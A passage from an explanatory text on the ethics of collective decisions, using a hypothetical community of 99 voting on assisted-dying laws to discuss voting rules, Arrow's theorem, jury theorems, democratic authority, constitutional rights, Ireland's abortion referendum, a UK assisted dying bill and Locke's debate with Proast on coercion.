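To see why these conditions lead to majority rule, suppose that 49 people prefer K, 49 prefer T and one is indifferent. May allowed voters to be indifferent, as Hansen (2009) explains in *Kenneth O. May*. Anonymity means that only these numbers matter. If everyone with a preference switched sides, neutrality would require the result to switch too. But the numbers would be the same as before, so the result would also have to stay the same, which is possible only if it is a tie. If the last voter then comes to prefer T, positive responsiveness means that T wins, and further votes for T can't undo this.

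Any rule other than majority rule for choosing between two options breaks at least one of May's conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, giving some people more votes than others breaks anonymity, and requiring a two-thirds majority for change breaks neutrality. The entry adds that breaking neutrality may sometimes be justified, as when a jury presumes that a defendant is innocent. Ruth could likewise argue that the 99 should presume in favour of the ban, because nobody can reverse a death. If they agreed to require two-thirds, K would survive, because the 59 votes for change fall short of the 66 needed. May's theorem identifies what Ruth and Omar disagree about without showing that she is wrong. It also doesn't address how strongly people feel or whether majorities are likely to be right.

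With three options, "the one that more voters prefer" can describe more than one rule. Theorists have since proved results like May's for several rules, including plurality rule and pairwise majority voting, that can produce different winners from the same voters' preferences.

### Three rules and three winners

The same 99 rankings produce a different law under each of three common rules:

| Rule | How it works | Result |
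|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Each person votes for one option, and the option with the most votes wins | **K**, with 40 votes to 35 for W and 24 for T |
| Run-off | The top two options go to a second vote | **W**, by 59 to 40 over K |
| Pairwise comparison | Every option faces every other, and an option that beats them all wins | **T**, by 59 to 40 over K and 64 to 35 over W |

Supporters of each law can claim that the people have chosen it. K has the most first choices, W has a majority in the final, and T would beat each rival in a two-way vote. An option that beats all its rivals this way is called a *Condorcet winner*, after the eighteenth-century French thinker Nicolas de Condorcet.

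The Borda count gives an option two points for each first choice and one for each second choice, so T wins with 123 points to 94 for W and 80 for K. Approval voting lets people vote for as many options as they like, and could elect any of the three. K wins if everyone approves only their favourite, and T wins if everyone approves their top two. W wins if the 24 supporters of T also approve W and everyone else approves only their favourite.

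Some of these claims are stronger than others. K wins under plurality even though 59 of the 99 people think it is the worst of the three laws. W wins the run-off only because T drops out before people can vote between the two. The main objection to T is that only 24 people rank it first, so it may have few enthusiastic defenders. That objection seems weaker, since 64 people prefer T to W.

In a 2022 special election for Alaska's seat in the US House of Representatives, voters ranked three candidates. Nick Begich was eliminated because he had the fewest first choices, and Mary Peltola then beat Sarah Palin. According to *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (2023), the full ballot records show that Begich would have beaten either of them in a two-way contest, and that Palin would have lost to either of the others. The official results were not enough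 to work this out, because they omitted the second choices of Peltola's and Palin's voters.

People who know the rule can also gain by voting insincerely. If the 99 use a run-off, supporters of K can expect to end up with W, which they like least. If 12 of them vote for T instead, T gets 36 votes, W gets 35 and K gets 28. K then drops out, and T beats W by 64 to 35. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if three or more options can win and a rule always picks exactly one, then either the rule is a dictatorship or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting her preferences.

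### Cycles

Pairwise comparison seems to give the best result for the 99, but it doesn't always give a result. Suppose their rankings were these instead:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | K | T | W |
| 33 | T | W | K |
| 33 | W | K | T |

The people in the last row may think the law should treat all suffering patients alike. They want help for everyone who suffers unbearably, but if they can't have that, they would rather keep the ban than let doctors turn patients away because they aren't dying.

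K now beats T, T beats W, and W beats K, each by 66 to 33. Each of the 99 people has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Whichever law the community adopts, two-thirds of its members would prefer a particular alternative.

If the 99 vote on two options first and then put the winner up against the third, the chairwoman can choose the law by choosing the order, because the option that enters last wins. K beats T but then loses to W, T beats W but then loses to K, and W beats K but then loses to T.

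A cycle doesn't require such a neat division. If ten of W's 35 supporters among the original 99 voters came to prefer the ban (K) to T, K would beat T by 50 to 49. T would still beat W, and W would still beat K.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could avoid these problems. He considered rules that take each person's ranking of the options and produce a single ranking for the whole community. He thought that such a rule should meet five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives in their modern form:

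1. **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
2. **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking from better to worse, possibly with ties. It is never a cycle.
3. **Weak Pareto.** If everyone prefers T to W, the community's ranking puts T above W.
4. **Non-dictatorship.** There is no one person whose preference for one option over another always becomes the community's preference, whatever everyone else wants.
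5. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The community's ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

By Arrow's theorem, no voting rule meets all five conditions when a finite group of two or more voters chooses among three or more options.

Pairwise comparison fails only the second condition, because it can produce cycles. Plurality fails the fifth. Among the original 99 voters, it ranks K above W by 40 votes to 35. If the 24 supporters of T decide that they like W slightly better than T, plurality ranks W above K by 59 to 40, although nobody has changed her mind about K and W. The Borda count avoids cycles but also fails the fifth condition.

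Critics have questioned whether a good rule needs to meet all five conditions. James Buchanan objected to the second because he thought Arrow should not have expected a group's preferences to be consistent like an individual's. Arrow replied that without consistent preferences, the choice can depend on how the group reaches it. This is why the chairwoman can get her way by choosing the order of votes.

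The political theorist Gerry Mackie objected to the fifth condition using the example of the 2000 US presidential election. It seems right that the public's ranking of George W. Bush and Al Gore shouldn't depend on what people think of Abraham Lincoln. But the condition also excludes what people thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot, and Mackie saw no good reason to call him irrelevant. Iain McLean defended the condition, arguing that giving it up invites manipulation. Under the Borda count, for example, voters can help their favourite by insincerely ranking its strongest rival last.

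Arrow also assumed that a rule can use only rankings. Some theorists want voters to grade each option instead, as teachers grade essays. Grading can avoid Arrow's result, but only if an "A" from Ruth means the same as an "A" from Omar.

### Options on a line

Another way out is to give up the first condition, since a rule may not need to handle every possible combination of rankings. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that cycles cannot occur among an odd number of voters if their preferences are *single-peaked*. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be arranged on a line so that each person has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. He also showed that the favourite of the median voter, who has as many people on one side of her as on the other, then beats every other option.

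The original 99 voters have single-peaked preferences if we arrange the laws by how much they permit, with K at one end, T in the middle and W at the other. Counting from the K end, the first 40 voters want K and the next 24 want T. The median voter is the fiftieth, who wants T, so T wins, as it did in the pairwise comparison.

The rankings that produced the three-way cycle are not single-peaked, however the three laws are ordered along a line. If they were, nobody would rank the middle law last, but each law is the last choice of 33 people. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, recommends checking the possible orders one by one as an exercise.

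Black's result gives the 99 another reason to talk before they vote. Even if they still disagree about which law is best, they will avoid a cycle if they come to see the question in the same terms, such as how much the law should permit. Some studies have compared people's preferences before and after organised group discussions, and the results fit the idea that discussion makes preferences more single-peaked, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that more work is needed. Discussion could also create a cycle where there had been none, for example if Omar convinced ten other supporters of W that T is so unfair to patients who aren't dying that the ban would be better.

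### Majorities that contradict themselves

Voters can keep their reasons to themselves, but judges usually have to give theirs. Suppose that the 99 adopt T, and that an opponent challenges it before a court of three judges. The judges agree that the law can stand only if doctors may help patients to die, and they vote on each step of the argument:

| | Consent can be free | Doctors may help if it is | Doctors may help |
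|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | **Yes**, 2 to 1 | **Yes**, 2 to 1 | **No**, 2 to 1 |

Judge B thinks that a dying patient can never be free from pressure. Judge C thinks that doctors must not help anyone to die, even if the patient consents freely. Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

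The decision depends on whether the court votes on the premises or the conclusion. If it votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from the results, T stands, even though two of the three judges think that doctors may not help. If it votes only on the conclusion, T falls, even though a majority rejects Judge B's reason for striking it down and a different majority rejects Judge C's.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem, like Arrow's, affects more than one rule. A cycle is an example of the problem. In the three-way cycle, majorities of the 99 accept that K is better than T and that T is better than W, but a majority denies that K is better than W.

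The problem also matters outside courts. A judge who later has to decide whether T covers a patient with dementia may want to know why the majority adopted it. But its supporters may have had incompatible reasons, none of which would have won a majority.

### How often cycles happen

If every possible ranking were equally common, cycles would become more likely as the number of voters and options grew. But real preferences follow patterns, and even weak patterns can make cycles much rarer.

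The largest body of evidence on national elections comes from *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025). They used surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, in which about 424,000 people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They turned the ratings into rankings and compared every pair of options. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle that left it without a Condorcet winner. Among the 41 presidential elections they found one such cycle, in Peru in 2011, but it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. In earlier research they found only two national elections that probably had a cycle, in Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016.

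Actual ranked ballots give similar results. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) found a Condorcet winner in 99.6% of 538 American elections and 98.7% of 1,070 Scottish ones. One exception was a 2022 school director election in Oakland, California. According to *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023), Hutchinson would have beaten Resnick head to head, Resnick would have beaten Manigo, and Manigo would have beaten Hutchinson.

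Outside public elections, Condorcet winners are less common. Todd and Volić found one in 74% of 22,309 internet polls. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a mixed collection of rankings, including sports results. Overall, 86% had an option that beat all the others, but only 37% of the city rankings did. Another 28% of the city rankings had a city that no other city beat but that tied with at least one. Another reason for the low figure may be that cities can be good or bad in many unrelated ways, whereas voters can often place parties on a line from left to right.

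Most of this evidence concerns parties and candidates, so it is an imperfect guide to a vote on assisted dying. Majority votes among the 99 probably won't cycle if nearly all of them judge the options by how much the law should permit, but a cycle is more likely if many also care about whether the law treats patients equally.

### Whether voting is arbitrary

The political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem to show that the idea of government by the will of the people is incoherent. He was right that "the will of the majority" can depend on the voting rule. Cycles are rare, but the rule can change the result even without one. The preferences of the original 99 voters form no cycle, yet plurality, a run-off and pairwise comparison each produce a different law.

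This doesn't make voting arbitrary. Arrow showed that no rule meets his conditions for every possible set of rankings, but a particular vote can still go well. If 60 of the 99 had put T first, all three rules would have chosen it. Even when the rules disagree, some facts about what people want stay the same, such as that 59 of the 99 prefer T to K. The rules also disagree less often in practice than in examples that philosophers design. In the elections that *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) covers, ranked-choice voting almost always elected the Condorcet winner.

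The 99 can therefore give reasons for preferring one rule to another, as they can for preferring one law to another. But they would do best to choose the rule before they know how everyone will vote. Once they know, the 40 supporters of K will want plurality, the 35 supporters of W will want a run-off, and the 24 supporters of T will want pairwise comparison, so a vote on the rule would repeat the vote on assisted dying. If the 99 have used run-offs for years, nobody chose the rule in order to get W, though supporters of T can still fairly complain that run-offs tend to eliminate compromises.

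## When a majority vote binds the losers

Suppose the 99 have used pairwise comparison for years, so nobody disputes the rule. T beats K by 59 to 40 and becomes law. Ruth, one of the 40, thinks the law now lets doctors do something wrong. She might obey it because she fears the police, or because resisting would be too much trouble. But the vote *binds* her only if the majority's support for T is itself a reason for her to comply.

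### Whether the majority is likely to be right

One possible reason is that the majority is more likely to be right than she is. Condorcet, who described voting cycles in 1785, proved the first *jury theorem* in the same work. It concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct, and it has two premises:

1. **Competence.** Each voter is more likely than not to choose the correct option, and all are equally likely to do so.
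2. **Independence.** Whether one voter is right makes no difference to the probability that another is.

If both premises hold, the probability that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the number of voters grows. Each vote is like a toss of a coin weighted slightly towards the right answer.

To find the probability that a majority of 101 voters is right, we add up the probabilities that exactly 51 are right, exactly 52, and so on up to 101. If each voter is right with probability p, the probability that exactly k are right is C(101, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(101 − k), where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of 101. The same method works for other odd numbers:

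| Number of voters | Majority right if p = 0.55 | Majority right if p = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 11 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 101 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 1,001 | More than 0.999 | Less than 0.001 |

The figures for the 99 are almost the same as for 101. If the theorem applied to their vote and p were 0.55, Ruth would have a reason to change her mind as well as to comply. But if p were 0.45, the vote would be evidence that she was right.

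Real voters are rarely independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, point out that votes can be correlated even if voters never influence each other, because they rely on the same evidence. If Omar's hospice records are wrong, they could mislead dozens of people. Voters may also copy an opinion leader. If each voter would be right with probability 0.55 alone, but has more than about a 9% chance of copying the same leader, the majority will probably be wrong whenever the leader is, even in a huge electorate.

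Dietrich and Spiekermann prefer a theorem that allows for misleading evidence, as long as voters are competent more often than not. Suppose that on four questions in five the evidence is sound and each voter is right with probability 0.6, while on the fifth it is misleading and the probability falls to 0.4. Larger electorates are still more reliable than smaller ones, but none can be right more than 80% of the time. In this version, discussion before the vote does not threaten independence and can make voters more competent.

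It is hard to know which column of the table the 99 belong in. To find out how often they are right about moral questions, someone would have to score their past votes against the correct answers, and they disagree about what those are. In reply to a related worry, Dietrich and Spiekermann say that people who learn they are usually wrong can reverse their judgements. A doctor whose patients keep outliving his predictions could do that, but Ruth has no comparable way to learn that she is usually wrong about morality.

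The theorem also doesn't show that everyone should vote. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) observe in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that people who want experts to decide can apply the theorem to the experts alone. Eleven doctors who are each right with probability 0.7 would reach the correct answer about 92% of the time, more often than 101 of their neighbours who are each right with probability 0.55.

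Most importantly, there must be a correct answer for the voters to find. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorems can apply to collective beliefs, actions and any other attitude that can be correct or incorrect, but it is controversial whether values and preferences can be. A realist can apply the theorem directly to the choice between K and T. An anti-realist who denies that either law is correct can apply it only to factual questions, such as how often doctors' predictions are wrong, or to questions that the voters judge by a shared standard. For example, if all 99 want safeguards that detect as many pressured patients as possible, they can be right or wrong about which of two safeguards detects more.

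The wording of a question does not always show whether it has a correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of the 2016 British referendum, which asked whether the country "should" stay in the European Union. Whether there was a fact for voters to get right depends on what "should" means and on whether moral realism is true.

The vote for T is poor evidence even about the facts. Ruth and Omar expect the same consequences from W and still vote differently, so their votes reflect their values rather than what they know about hospices. If the 99 want to use the theorem, they should vote on the factual questions separately.

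### Whether majority rule is fair

Ruth might have a reason to comply with the vote even if the majority is wrong. For Waldron, that reason is equal respect. As Murray explains, Waldron starts from the view that each person is a moral agent with dignity and autonomy, which he thinks we already assume when we say that people have rights. If Ruth and Omar can both think seriously about how their community should live, then respecting them when they disagree means giving them an equal say. If Ruth overrode the vote, she would be treating her own judgement as worth more than her neighbours'.

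Realists have several replies. Joseph Raz says that respecting people doesn't require us to stop acting on true beliefs that they dispute. Cécile Fabre asks why a person's view should prevail if it is wrong. Enoch adds that we can respect people and still recognise that they can be stupid or morally corrupt. An anti-realist can reject these replies, but equal respect gives her a reason to obey only if she cares about it.

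In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano argues that a society should advance everyone's interests equally, and in a way that its members can *see* is equal. People are fallible, know their own lives best and tend to confuse what is good for them with what is fair. If a few wise people decided for everyone, the others would have no good way to tell whether they were being treated as equals, but everyone can see that an equal vote treats them as equals. Christiano therefore thinks that democratic decisions have authority even over people who correctly believe them to be unjust, but that a majority loses this authority if it takes away a minority's vote or basic liberties.

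Niko Kolodny argues, most fully in *The Pecking Order* (2023), that people have a claim not to be set beneath anyone else in a social hierarchy. Someone who has more power than Ruth over the rules she lives under is to that extent above her. If everyone has an equal opportunity to influence those rules, she can lose a vote without anyone being above her. This argument doesn't require the majority to be wise, and it explains why an unequal vote can be insulting even to someone who never uses it.

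All three arguments depend on some form of equality, and people have often denied that others were their equals. The arguments also don't obviously support majority rule over other procedures, such as a lottery. If the 99 wrote their choices between K and T on slips of paper and drew one at random, everyone would have an equal chance of deciding the law, and Ruth's side would have a 40 in 99 chance of winning. People who always lose under majority rule may well think a lottery fairer. To explain why the 59 should win every time, we need another premise, such as that as few people as possible should live under a law they oppose.

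### Kelsen's argument from relativism

Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist who helped draft his country's 1920 constitution, accepted the premise that there is no objective moral law. In *The Essence and Value of Democracy* (1920, revised in 1929), he began with people's desire to be free from the will of others. A community could hardly have laws if everyone had to approve each one. Majority rule is the nearest practical substitute for unanimity, because it keeps more people in agreement with the law than opposed to it. If a community of 99 people needed a two-thirds vote to repeal a law, 59 of them could oppose it and still have to live under it.

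Kelsen also thought that democracy suits people who reject absolute values:

1. Nobody can show that any political view is absolutely correct.
2. So everyone should allow that a view opposed to their own may be as good.
3. So a community should let all views compete for support and follow the majority, while leaving the minority free to become a majority later.

Kelsen illustrated this with the trial of Jesus in the Gospel of John. Pontius Pilate asks what truth is and, without waiting for an answer, lets the crowd choose which prisoner to release. The crowd chooses Barabbas, a robber. Kelsen admitted that believers might see the story as an argument against democracy, but said that they could make that argument only if they were as certain of their political truth as Jesus was of his.

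The story shows why someone who is certain might reject a vote, but not that someone who is uncertain must accept one. The second and third steps are claims about what people should do, and relativism alone doesn't support any such claim, including the call for tolerance that Williams's vulgar relativist wanted to draw from it. Benito Mussolini wrote in 1921 that if all ideologies are equally valid, anyone may create his own and impose it with all the energy he has. Relativism doesn't imply his conclusion either, but it doesn't rule it out.

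Kelsen's argument works better as advice to people who already want freedom and see their neighbours as equals. If they also believe that no moral authority stands above them, they have nobody to consult but each other. Ruth could accept this even though she is sure that T is wrong, as long as she wants protection from other people's certainties and is willing to give them the same protection from hers. But a moral realist could value freedom and equality just as much, so the argument depends little on relativism.

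### What justifies the procedure

Suppose Edwin, another supporter of K, thinks only people who have nursed the dying are entitled to decide this question. Most of the 59 have not done this. They can't answer him by holding a vote on who should vote, because he would object to that vote too.

A vote has to follow rules, such as counting everyone's ballot equally, and these rules rest on moral assumptions that some of the people affected may reject. If nobody can justify the rules to those people, it is unclear how following the rules could justify the result. Steingrüber and Baum call this the bootstrapping problem. They raise it about proposals to let the public choose an AI system's values, but it applies to any democratic procedure.

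People who argue that we should vote *because* we are uncertain about morality face a related difficulty. They also have to claim that coercing others without a good justification is wrong, which is itself a moral claim. One possible answer is that we can be more certain of some moral claims than others. A person might be very unsure about assisted dying and still be confident that nobody should impose their will on others without a good reason.

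A realist can say that people are moral equals whether Edwin likes it or not. That may be true, but Edwin can claim the same status for his own principle. An anti-realist can look for a reason in Edwin's own views for him to accept the vote. He may have relied on equal votes last year, when the community funded the hospice where he works. People who have nursed the dying also disagree about assisted dying, so he needs some way to settle their disputes. If he would count their votes equally, he has to explain why that is fair for nurses but not for their neighbours. Or he may prefer losing occasionally to fighting. This last reason is prudential, and it becomes much weaker if his side always loses.

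If none of this persuades him, the community can still enforce T against him, but it can't give him a justification that he accepts. Edwin's rule faces the same challenge from everyone it excludes, and so would rule by judges, priests or a king. The problem is therefore no reason to prefer any of these to majority rule, though it does show that majority rule isn't morally neutral.

### Lincoln, Douglas and the tyranny of the majority

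A majority can also use a fair-looking procedure to do terrible things to people who lose or who have no vote. Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas argued about this in seven public debates across Illinois in 1858, when Lincoln challenged Douglas for his seat in the US Senate. Douglas was the main author of the Kansas-Nebraska Act of 1854, which let the settlers of those territories decide whether to allow slavery, a policy he called popular sovereignty. He had said he didn't care whether the people of Kansas voted slavery down or up, as long as the decision was theirs.

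Lincoln replied that only someone who saw nothing wrong with slavery could say this, because nobody can consistently be indifferent to whether a wrong wins a vote. In an 1854 speech at Peoria, he had also objected that a white man practises self-government when he governs himself, but despotism when he also governs another man without that man's consent.

The second objection doesn't depend on moral realism. Enslaved people had no vote in Kansas, so popular sovereignty failed by the standards of equal respect, public equality and equal influence. Douglas could defend it only by leaving them out of "the people", and he said openly that white men had made the government for white men. Lincoln based his opposition to slavery on the natural rights in the Declaration of Independence, but he didn't apply his argument about consent consistently. At the debate in Charleston he said he was not in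 favour of letting Black people vote.

Popular sovereignty also failed to get the losers to accept the result. In the Kansas election of March 1855, thousands of men from the slave state of Missouri crossed the border to vote, and settlers on the two sides were soon killing each other. Douglas kept his Senate seat, but Lincoln won the presidency in 1860, and civil war followed.

Lincoln's first objection is harder to apply to the 99, because both sides can use it. Ruth can say that she cannot be indifferent to whether her neighbours vote for a wrongful killing, and Omar can say the same about a vote to make a patient suffer for weeks against her will. But unlike the people enslaved in the territories, the patients in this community can vote, and Ruth can keep campaigning.

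### When the losers care more

Even if everyone has a vote, a majority with little at stake can seriously harm a minority. Suppose that, in a vote between K and W, 51 people would be slightly more comfortable if the ban stayed, each gaining 1 unit of wellbeing. The other 48 dread a slow death and would each lose 5 units if it did. K wins by 51 to 48, but the net effect on wellbeing is 51 − 240 = −189 units.

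In principle, the 48 could bargain. If each paid 2.125 units, each of the 51 could receive 2. Everyone would then be better off than under K, because the 51 would gain 2 instead of 1 and the 48 would lose 2.125 instead of 5. In practice, people would exaggerate how much they cared, the rich could outbid the poor, and Ruth would be appalled if someone offered to buy her vote on whether doctors may help people to die.

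Adding up gains and losses also requires the moral assumptions that we can compare one person's loss with another's and that a large enough total loss should outweigh a majority. Strong feelings, such as slaveholders' desire to keep their slaves, don't always deserve extra weight.

### Constitutional rights

The usual remedy is to put some rights in a constitution, where an ordinary majority can't remove them. This raises the question of why those rights bind people who disagree with them. William Rehnquist, then a US Supreme Court justice, argued in a 1976 lecture, *The Notion of a Living Constitution*, that constitutional safeguards acquire a kind of moral rightness simply because the people have adopted them, not because of any intrinsic worth or someone's idea of natural justice. He thought nobody could logically prove one person's judgements of conscience superior to another's, so judges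 had no business enforcing their own.

Natural lawyers, including the Lincoln scholar Harry Jaffa, answer that this gives enactment too much power. The original US Constitution required people to return escaped slaves to their owners. If adoption alone makes a provision morally right, this one was as right as freedom of speech. Natural lawyers say some rights come before any constitution, and that people write them down to protect them. Aquinas held that an unjust law doesn't bind anyone in conscience.

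Rehnquist's position is stronger as a claim about what judges should do than as a claim about what is right. A judge might think that the slavery clause was evil and also that the people, not she, should remove it. But his position still faces the bootstrapping problem, since someone can ask why the people's adoption of a rule should make it right, particularly when those people died two centuries ago. The natural lawyer has to say who decides which rights come first. If a court decides, its judges will disagree and take a majority vote, as Waldron points out.

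Among the 99, constitutional rights are unlikely to settle the choice between K, T and W, because Ruth would appeal to a right to life and Omar to a right to decide how one's own life ends.

### Ireland's vote on abortion

In 1983 Irish voters approved, by 67% to 33%, a constitutional amendment that gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's and ruled out nearly all abortions. In 2016 the government set up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 members of the public, chaired by a Supreme Court judge. Over five weekends the members heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners and women who had faced the decision of whether to have an abortion, and then voted in secret. Of those who voted, 87% were against keeping the amendment as it was, and 64% wanted abortion to be lawful for any reason, though most of these favoured a time limit.

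After a parliamentary committee considered the recommendations, the government held a referendum on 25 May 2018. Voters repealed the amendment by 66% to 34%. Parliament passed a law allowing abortion on request up to 12 weeks, and services began in January 2019.

The losing side largely accepted the referendum result without agreeing with it. The courts dismissed a few legal challenges, and most opponents turned to ordinary politics. One member of parliament, Peadar Tóibín, left Sinn Féin and founded a small party that opposes abortion. The main campaign against repeal said that a wrong doesn't become right because a majority supports it, but few opponents denied that the vote had settled what the law was.

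A two-thirds majority put Ireland's abortion ban in the constitution in 1983, and another two-thirds majority removed it 35 years later, which shows that a decision can last for decades without becoming an agreement. Nobody under 52 at the second vote had been old enough to vote in the first, so the reversal was due in part to new voters and not only to people changing their minds. Opinion had already been changing for years before the Citizens' Assembly met, so we can't tell how much the Assembly affected the result.

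### The assisted dying bill for England and Wales

The British Parliament recently voted on almost the same question as the 99 did. Under its bill, which resembled T, adults with less than six months to live could ask for help to die, subject to approval by two doctors and an expert panel. Members of parliament (MPs) never voted on anything like W.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | The elected House of Commons backs the bill in principle, by 330 to 275 |
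| June 2025 | The Commons passes the bill by 314 to 291 |
| April 2026 | The bill runs out of time in the unelected House of Lords |
| September 2026 | The Commons rejects a nearly identical bill by 286 to 270 |

The elected chamber voted in June 2025 to change the ban on assisted dying, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended, and the ban stayed in force. According to the Institute for Government's *What has happened to the assisted dying bill?*, members of the Lords had tabled over 1,200 amendments and spent 14 days debating them in committee. Eight peers with medical or nursing backgrounds, all supporters of reform, wrote that the failure to hold a vote had damaged public trust in Parliament, according to the BMJ Group. Opponents could answer that the Lords exists to examine bills, and that peers had raised serious concerns about safeguards.

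Supporters hoped to override the Lords with the Parliament Act, which allows a bill to become law without the Lords' consent if the Commons passes it in two successive sessions. The second bill had to be essentially identical to the first, so MPs couldn't freely rewrite the parts they disliked. MPs rejected the second bill in September 2026, so this time there was a decision, which was to keep the ban.

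Some MPs had changed their minds. Janet Daby said that her conscience had not been at peace since she voted for the first bill, according to Christian Today's *MPs vote against assisted suicide in 'victory for hope, compassion and life'*. The bill lost because the number of votes in favour fell from 314 to 270. The number against also fell slightly, from 291 to 286, and 49 fewer MPs took part in the vote. MPs also heard a factual argument from Zubir Ahmed, an MP and cancer surgeon, who said that he was wrong as often as right when he had to predict whether a patient had six months to live, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.K. lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026).

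It is too early to say whether the losers will accept the result, but they have shown no sign of giving up. Right To Life UK said the vote had settled the issue for a generation, but Lauren Edwards, the bill's sponsor, said Parliament would have to take it up again, and the campaign group Dignity in Dying said the issue was "not going away", as The Straits Times' *UK lawmakers throw out Bill to legalise assisted dying* reported. Both sides have reason to think a future vote could go differently, since the result would have been reversed if nine MPs had switched sides.

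That is probably the clearest difference from Ireland, where the margin was about 700,000 votes and the whole electorate could vote. A narrow vote can be as valid as an overwhelming one, but the losers have more hope of winning next time. The British losers can also point out that the Commons had already voted for the bill twice. In the meantime, anyone in England and Wales who helps another person to die can go to prison for up to 14 years, whatever they think of the vote.

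## Using force: what coercion can and cannot settle

T only permits doctors to help dying patients, but people who obstruct it or go beyond it can still face coercion, which means being made to act against their will by force, threat or the removal of their alternatives. Suppose Edwin blocks the surgery door on the day of the first assisted death. Someone will have to move him. Omar has a friend with a painful illness that won't kill her. If he gets her a lethal drug, he breaks the law by doing more than T permits, and the community has to decide whether to punish him.

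### Three uses of force

Moving Edwin from the door enforces a vote. If Edwin and some armed friends closed the surgery for good and declared that K was the law again, they would impose a view without a vote. If the 59 then armed themselves and neither side yielded, there would be a war.

| Use of force | What it can settle | What it cannot settle alone |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing a vote | A decision. It can also protect acceptance, because people comply more willingly when others can't break the law for free | Agreement, since the losers may still think the law is wrong |
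| Imposing a view without a vote | A decision, for as long as the people in charge can keep up the pressure | Acceptance, since most people have only fear as a reason to comply |
| War | A decision, if one side wins | Anything at all, if neither side wins |

The Korean War ended in 1953 with an armistice but no peace treaty, so three years of fighting did not settle who should govern Korea. Even a clear victory shows only which side fought better. For example, the 40 supporters of K could probably beat the 59 if they had most of the guns.

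Fear alone is not acceptance, but people can come to accept a law that began with force. Ruth, for example, may find after five years that T has not led to the deaths she dreaded. It is harder to see how force could produce agreement, a question two English writers argued about in the seventeenth century.

### Locke and Proast on force and belief

The philosopher John Locke, in *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), argued that governments should not try to save people's souls:

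1. A government's power consists only in outward force.
2. True religion consists in the inward persuasion of the mind.
3. Outward force cannot make anyone believe anything. Prison and torture can change what people profess, but only "light and evidence" can change their opinions.
4. So a government has no means of bringing people to true religion.

Locke also had an argument that did not depend on the third step. Rulers disagree about religion, and he thought there was only one way to heaven. If everyone had to adopt their ruler's religion, most people would be damned, and salvation would depend on where a person was born.

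Jonas Proast, in *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider'd and Answer'd* (1690), accepted that force cannot compel belief but thought it could still help "indirectly and at a distance". He observed that most people take their religion from their upbringing or from someone they admire, then study only their own side's arguments and grow angry with anyone who questions them. Pleading with them does no good, but a moderate penalty might make them listen to arguments that could then persuade them. Proast ruled out burning, maiming and ruining people because such cruelty makes both victims and spectators hate the religion behind it. He did not say exactly how much force was right.

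Force might also work through habit. An article from Oxford University Press connects Proast's argument to Blaise Pascal's view that people cannot believe at will but can come to believe by going to Mass and mixing with believers.

Locke answered in *A third letter for toleration* (1692) that the penalties would stop as soon as people conformed. People can easily profess a religion they don't believe, so the government would get conformity without knowing whether anyone had changed their mind. He also asked why only dissenters should suffer for failing to examine their religion, when many members of the national church had never examined theirs.

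These are good objections to Proast's scheme, but they don't rescue Locke's third step. Waldron (1988) judged the argument inadequate in *Locke, Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution*. A government that bans some books and makes people listen to certain sermons can influence what they believe without ordering them to believe it. According to John William Tate, Locke abandoned this argument under Proast's criticism and relied on other arguments.

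Bou‐Habib (2003), in *Locke, Sincerity and the Rationality of Persecution*, thinks Locke had a better argument, that coercion cannot give people the right intentions. This matters a great deal if God wants sincere worship, but less to the 99, who need Edwin to leave the doorway whatever his intentions. Another defence of Locke, *Lockean toleration and the victim's perspective* (2015), emphasises his claim that persecution makes its victims distrustful and hostile, and so less likely to convert. Proast said much the same about cruel penalties, so he and Locke disagreed mainly about mild ones.

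Suppose the 99 fined supporters of K until they attended a talk by patients who want help to die. Ruth would reasonably suspect that the organisers wanted her to give in rather than to think. If everyone had to hear both sides, as jurors do, the rule would be closer to what Proast said he wanted. But he also assumed that careful examination leads people towards the truth, so even a ruler with the wrong religion would do little harm by making people examine it. If there is no moral truth, examination cannot lead people towards it, though force can still change what they hear and get used to.

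### What happened after same-sex marriage became law

Same-sex marriage in the United States offers a modern test of whether laws change attitudes. Massachusetts legalised it in 2004, and other states followed at different times until the Supreme Court legalised it everywhere in June 2015. In *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias*, Ofosu, Chambers and colleagues (2019) used these differences in timing to compare each state's trend in attitudes before and after legalisation. Their data were about a million responses collected over 12 years from a website where volunteers report their feelings about gay people and take a test of how quickly they pair gay people with good and bad words.

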